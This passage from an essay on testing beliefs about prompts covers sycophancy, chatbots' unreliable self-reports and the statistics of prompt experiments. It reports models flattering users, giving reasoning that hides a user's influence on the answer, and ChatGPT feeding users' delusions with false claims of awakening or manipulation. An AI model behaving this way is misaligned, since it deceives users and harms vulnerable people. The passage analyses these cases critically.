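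Models tend to agree with users partly because developers train them on people's preferences between answers, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the update had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

A model that switches to a user's answer may also seem to have reached it independently. In Young's experiment, when a model switched to the user's suggested answer, its reasoning acknowledged the suggestion only 53.9% of the time. In the other cases, the user would see an argument for the answer but no sign that the suggestion had influenced it.

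This makes a model's answers poor evidence in disputes about the model. During the complaints about ChatGPT's laziness, one user could have asked whether it was slowing down for the holidays, and another whether OpenAI had cut its computing budget. If ChatGPT had said yes to both, each user would have had a screenshot that seemed to settle the argument. But ChatGPT had no access to OpenAI's budget and could not compare its December answers with its May ones.

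The eigenprompt's instruction to return "!!!!" when company policies prevented a straight answer could mislead users in a similar way. The instruction implies that such policies exist and that the user expects to run into them, so the model may return the exclamation marks whenever a question seems like the kind a company would restrict. A user who sees them may mistake them for evidence of an actual policy.

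The most serious cases involve people who came to believe they had awakened a chatbot. The journalist Miles Klee described several in *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (2025). A woman in Idaho said her husband, a mechanic, had started using ChatGPT to solve problems at work and to translate. Later it told him that his questions had ignited a spark, that it could now feel, and that he was the "spark bearer" who had brought it to life.

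Klee's account comes from the man's wife and doesn't show the conversation step by step, but such conversations may develop like this. A user asks whether the chatbot has feelings and gets a cautious but interested reply. The user responds warmly, and both messages become part of the text that the model continues. Its training text includes many stories about machines that become conscious, so a conversation that starts to resemble one is likely to keep doing so. If the product stores details and adds them to later prompts, the same character can return the next day, which will look like evidence of a lasting mind.

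Challenging the chatbot doesn't necessarily help. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in June 2025 on a Manhattan accountant whom ChatGPT had encouraged to believe that he was living in a false reality. When he became suspicious and accused it of lying, it replied that it had manipulated him, had done the same to 12 other people and was now undergoing a "moral reformation". He believed this too, although it was another self-report and fitted his new theory as well as the earlier statements had fitted the old one.

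We can't tell from these accounts how common such experiences are, because journalists look for striking cases. Nor can we tell whether language models have experiences, a question Lindsey deliberately leaves open. A chatbot's claim to be conscious is weak evidence if the user led it to say so, and its denial is also weak evidence, because developers can train a model to deny having feelings without first finding out whether it has any.

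## Testing a belief about prompting, and getting it corrected

Beliefs about prompts are much easier to test than beliefs about dogs, which remember earlier corrections. A model starts every new conversation with the same weights, so a developer can try the same task with and without a phrase as often as the budget allows. Few developers do this thoroughly, partly because they underestimate how many trials it takes.

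### The steps of a test

Suppose a company uses a model to send customers' letters to the right department, and it gets 70% of them right. Someone suggests adding "Take a deep breath and think carefully" to the prompt. To find out whether this helps, the company could do the following:

1. Write down a prediction that could fail, such as "the sentence will raise the share of correctly sorted letters by three percentage points". Nobody could show that the model had failed to "engage more deeply".
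2. Decide what counts as a correct answer before seeing any results, so that nobody can later decide that longer answers were better ones.
3. Collect many letters of the kinds customers really send.
4. Have the model sort every letter with both versions of the prompt, alternating between them so that a change in the service affects both equally.
5. Repeat each letter several times, always in a new conversation.
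6. Add a third version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "The office is on the second floor of the building." If this helps just as much, the advice about breathing was not the reason.
7. Keep the letters, and run the test again when the model changes.

*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) shows what a control like the irrelevant sentence can reveal. The researchers had trained a small model on French alone, and they put a French–English word list before each question in some English tests. Scores on three tests rose by five to nine points, as if the model were using the list to translate. They then tried other lists while keeping the answer format the same. The relevant list raised scores by 2.33 points, and a list of unrelated entries raised them by 2.60. Much of the original gain had come from a difference in the answer format.

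*Form, Not Content?* (2026) uses a similar control for small coding models that try again after receiving information about an error. The control message keeps the form of the original but removes or mixes up its information. The models get the same number of attempts with either message, because a second attempt may succeed whatever the message contains.

### How many letters?

The number of trials depends mostly on how small an effect the company wants to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a real effect. If every trial uses a different letter, each version of the prompt needs about

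*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. For 70% and 73%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.197) / 0.0009, or about 3,550. For 70% and 80%, it is only about 290. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of trials.

Using the same letters for both versions reduces the number. Some letters are easier than others, so if the versions get different letters, one may do better just because it got more of the easy ones. With the same letters, this can't happen, and only the letters on which the versions disagree affect the comparison.

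The table assumes that the model sorts the easy half of the letters correctly 95% of the time and the hard half 45% of the time, and that the new sentence helps only with the hard half.

| Success rate without and with the sentence | Letters per version, if each version gets different letters | Letters, if both versions get the same ones | Letters, if both versions also answer each one ten times |
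|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 73% | 3,550 | 2,590 | 270 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 930 | 100 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 230 | 30 |

Pairing cuts the number of letters needed by about a quarter in the first two rows. It would cut more if the model were more consistent, because the two versions would then disagree less often by chance. Repeating each letter reduces the number of letters needed but not the total number of answers, since 270 letters with ten answers each still take 2,700 answers per version.

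Repetition also helps less when a phrase has different effects on different tasks, as "please" did in the Wharton experiment. If a phrase added 20 points on half the letters and subtracted 14 on the rest, its average effect would again be three points, but the company would need at least 250 letters to detect it, however many times it repeated each one.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula for such calculations, and one of its examples uses 198 questions, the same number as the Wharton experiment. Under Miller's assumptions, a test of that size could reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Those assumptions are for comparing two different models. One model's answers to two prompts would probably agree more often, so the test could detect smaller differences.

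Miller advises developers against setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. On a true-or-false test, the model would then always correctly answer a question it used to get right 55% of the time, and always miss one it used to get right 45% of the time. In Miller's example, the average score becomes no more precise than it was with one ordinary answer per question, and repeating the questions can no longer improve its precision.

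Testers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Ten rewordings of one letter provide less evidence than ten independent letters, because a model that misunderstands one rewording will probably misunderstand the others. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the margin of error on one well-known reading test, which has many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical tests of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

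### Testing twenty phrases at once

People who collect prompting tips usually have more than one to try. Suppose the company tests 20 phrases, none of which has any effect, and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05. Each phrase has a 95% chance of correctly failing the test, so the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The other 64% of the time, at least one useless phrase will appear to change the results.

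One remedy is to demand stronger evidence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes a correction called Holm's procedure. With 20 phrases, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, before any phrase counts as a success. The library applies the correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. But at a threshold of 0.0025, telling 73% from 70% takes about 6,760 independent trials per version, nearly twice as many as before.

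It takes less work to test all 20 phrases roughly, then retest the best one on new letters. If that phrase came first only by luck, it will probably not do as well the second time.

### What developers do in practice

For *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 developers who had built prompts into software. The developers described fast trial and error, in which they changed the prompt, looked at some answers and changed it again. One called prompting "a science of faith". Eleven, including some who had written dozens of prompts, said they were not always confident that they understood how the model would behave.

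Their beliefs also conflicted. Nine put examples in their prompts to get better results, while three thought that examples made the model copy them too closely. Both groups may have been right about their own tasks.

One developer wanted short explanations of computer code for people who could not program. Telling the model to write for a sixth grader produced long answers, and asking for short ones did not help. The answers became shorter when the developer added that "sixth graders don't really like reading". This sentence also repeated the request for brevity, but someone could easily conclude from the result that models take account of a reader's feelings. A fair test of that theory would have compared the sentence with "Use no more than two sentences".

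Another developer usually checked a change by hand on three or four examples, or on 50 to 100 when a proper test was available. A prompt that works 70% of the time will pass all four checks 24% of the time, while one that works 90% of the time will fail at least one of them 34% of the time. With 100 independent trials per version, a developer can reliably detect only a large improvement, from 70% to about 86%. That is enough to catch a prompt that has stopped working, but not to tell whether adding "please" makes a small improvement.

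Developers of more complicated products also rely mainly on their own judgement. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had built agents already in use or on trial. Of the 53 who answered a question about prompts, 34% wrote them by hand, 45% wrote them with a model's help and 9% used software that searches for better prompts. People checked the results in 74% of the 31 systems for which there was an answer. The respondents came largely from AI events and the researchers' professional networks, so the figures may not represent developers in general.

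Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and 15 of them had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers), often for good reasons. Some teams in regulated industries had to spend months collecting and labelling data, and an insurance agent's mistakes might be discovered only when a patient's approval was delayed or the company lost money.

Without a benchmark, developers also have trouble retesting prompts when the model changes. One developer in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* said that a minor version change "broke almost everything". A team in the later study kept an old model running beside the new one because the team's prompts and tests depended on how the old model behaved.

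### Where a correction might come from

Most developers will never run a test with thousands of trials, so they depend on other people's. Published experiments are the most reliable of these, but they may cover an old model or a different task from the developer's. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) wanted to test encouraging prompts on well-known commercial models. They could not afford the 12,000 requests per model that their design required, so they used three smaller models whose weights anyone can download.

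Research also has to reach the people who write prompts. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers. Three mentioned research papers as a source, four mentioned official guides, and three mentioned posts on Reddit or Twitter.

The companies that make models are better placed to correct outdated advice, because they can test their newest models and revise their guides. But their guides often give a rule without the measurements behind it, so readers can't tell a tested rule from a habit. Six of the 20 developers doubted whether such resources improved their prompts. One of them followed the experts anyway, saying, "I just take it they know better than me."

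Software for testing prompts is now common, but it leaves some of the hardest work to the developer. In *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) listed 50 questions that developers ask when they change a prompt, and found that none of the 72 tools they checked helped to answer 16 of them. One of the 16 was how well the test examples represent real use, which 90% of the developers who rated the question said they often needed to know. Another was why somebody had made an earlier change.

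A test score may also lead to no change. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products with language models, and 17 had trouble turning test results into improvements. One team measured how well the customer's documents supported a chatbot's answers. A team member asked what to do if the score was 0.5, and the best answer was "we'll monitor for trends".

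A low score could be due to the prompt, the model, the document search or a combination of these. Comparing two prompts that differ in one sentence avoids this ambiguity, but it tests only the effect of that sentence.

### Letting software search for the prompt

Automatic prompt optimisation searches for better prompts without needing a theory of how models think. A program, usually with a language model's help, writes variations on a prompt, scores them on tasks with known answers and keeps the best. It then repeats the process with those.

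Battle and Gollapudi compared this with encouragement. They made 60 standing instructions, one of them blank, by combining openings such as "You are highly intelligent", plain task descriptions, and endings such as "This will be fun!" They tested these on up to 100 math problems, with and without a request to reason step by step, and concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend". For the largest model, Llama 2 70B, no instruction beat the blank one unless the model also reasoned step by step.

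With the smallest model, Mistral 7B, none of the 60 instructions did worse than the blank one when the model reasoned step by step. Some of them contained no encouragement, only a plain sentence such as "Solve the following math question", so having any instruction at all may have been what helped.

The optimiser's best prompt, which no folk theory would have suggested, addressed the model as the crew of a starship and started the model's answer with an entry in a captain's log. Battle and Gollapudi reported that optimised prompts nearly always equalled or beat the encouraging ones, but the average they used included the problems used to develop the optimised prompts.

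The results were less impressive on new problems. The starship prompt solved 66% of the 50 problems used to develop it but only 52% of 50 others. The same model had solved 60% of that second set with no standing instruction. In the largest trial, with 100 new problems, optimised prompts scored 39%, 46% and 60% on the three models, compared with 35%, 47% and 63% for blank instructions. These differences could all be due to chance. Anyone who concluded from the starship prompt that models are fond of science fiction would be adopting a new folk theory on very little evidence.

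Optimisers have improved since, but so have the models, which may leave less to gain. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested six optimisers on eight models using chess puzzles. Some models improved, but no optimiser raised GPT-5.6's average score. The researchers marked improvements with a p-value below 0.05 and did not correct for the number of comparisons. With 48 combinations of model and optimiser, two or three would be marked by chance even if no optimiser worked.

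*Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that four families of optimisers produced no gains on strong reasoning models, and that some runs made the prompt worse. It recommends treating an optimised prompt as a hypothesis and comparing it with the original on the same tasks before using it. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) adds that the kinds of edit that help on some types of task hurt on others. An optimised prompt is therefore no more likely than a human tip to work on every type of task.

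An optimiser also ignores anything its score leaves out. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran three optimisers on questions whose answers had to include citations in a fixed format. The share of correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, but the share without valid citations also rose, by 11 to 42 points.

The optimised prompts led the model to write out reasoning before the required output, and a 200-token limit then cut off many responses before any answer appeared. The prompts had not made the model careless about citations. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the cut-offs disappeared and accuracy rose further. Neither accuracy nor citations alone would have shown a developer what was wrong.

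### Watching models in ordinary use

All these tests put the model in an artificial situation, so their results call for caution. Schenkel watched his wolves carefully, but what he saw depended partly on the enclosure, whereas Mech based his account of family packs on years of fieldwork. A model may likewise behave differently when answering exam questions one at a time than in a long conversation with an upset customer. The choice of test can also hide an ability. The primatologist Frans de Waal has described how researchers thought other primates were poor at recognising faces because they had tested them mostly on human faces.

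The argument for observation is strongest when nobody yet knows what to measure. Twelve of the 19 people whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed began with "vibe checks", trying out a product informally and noting what felt wrong. One team thought its chatbot was fine until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising. Another team watched a product do something only loosely related to a user's request, which delighted the user even though the developers considered it a bug.

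A benchmark would probably have missed both reactions, because a test can only score qualities that somebody has thought of. An average can also hide a rare but serious error. One developer pointed out that a single wrong word in a medical report can outweigh everything the report gets right, and a score of 99% does not show whether the remaining 1% includes such a word.

Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to language models, not just a stopgap until better measurements are available. This is convincing for tone and usefulness, but less so for choosing between two similar prompts, since nobody can feel the difference between 70% and 73%.

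Observation in a natural setting does not correct a theory by itself, either. Mech watched wild wolves on Isle Royale and still interpreted their behavior using Schenkel's theory. People had been using ChatGPT for a year when some of them decided it was taking a winter break.

Holtzman and Tan want researchers to use both exploratory prompting, where people try things out to discover new behaviour, and prompting studies, where they vary the prompt systematically to test a falsifiable claim. For example, researchers exploring an early version of GPT-4 reported many impressive new abilities, and later studies found the limits of some of them. The model could decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding a message with it. It also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 places, which are common on the internet, than with others.

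Critics object that researchers can keep changing a prompt until they get the result they want. Holtzman and Tan reply that better results from a better prompt show what the model can do with that prompt. This reply holds only if the prompt also succeeds on new tasks, and it isn't clear that the starship prompt did.

Experiments are far easier to run on a model than on wolves. Mech could not repeat the summer of 1990 with one wolf removed, but a developer can save a conversation and rerun it many times with one sentence changed. The developer with the reluctant sixth graders could have replaced that sentence with a plain word limit and compared the lengths of 50 answers within minutes.

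Companies can also run A/B tests during ordinary use, as some teams in Pan and colleagues' study did. Each customer gets one of two versions at random, and the company compares what happens next, such as how many customers have to write again. This measures something that matters to the business and includes situations that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. But each customer sees only one version, so the comparison loses the advantage of pairing. A service with 200 new customers a day would need about five weeks to tell 73% from 70%.
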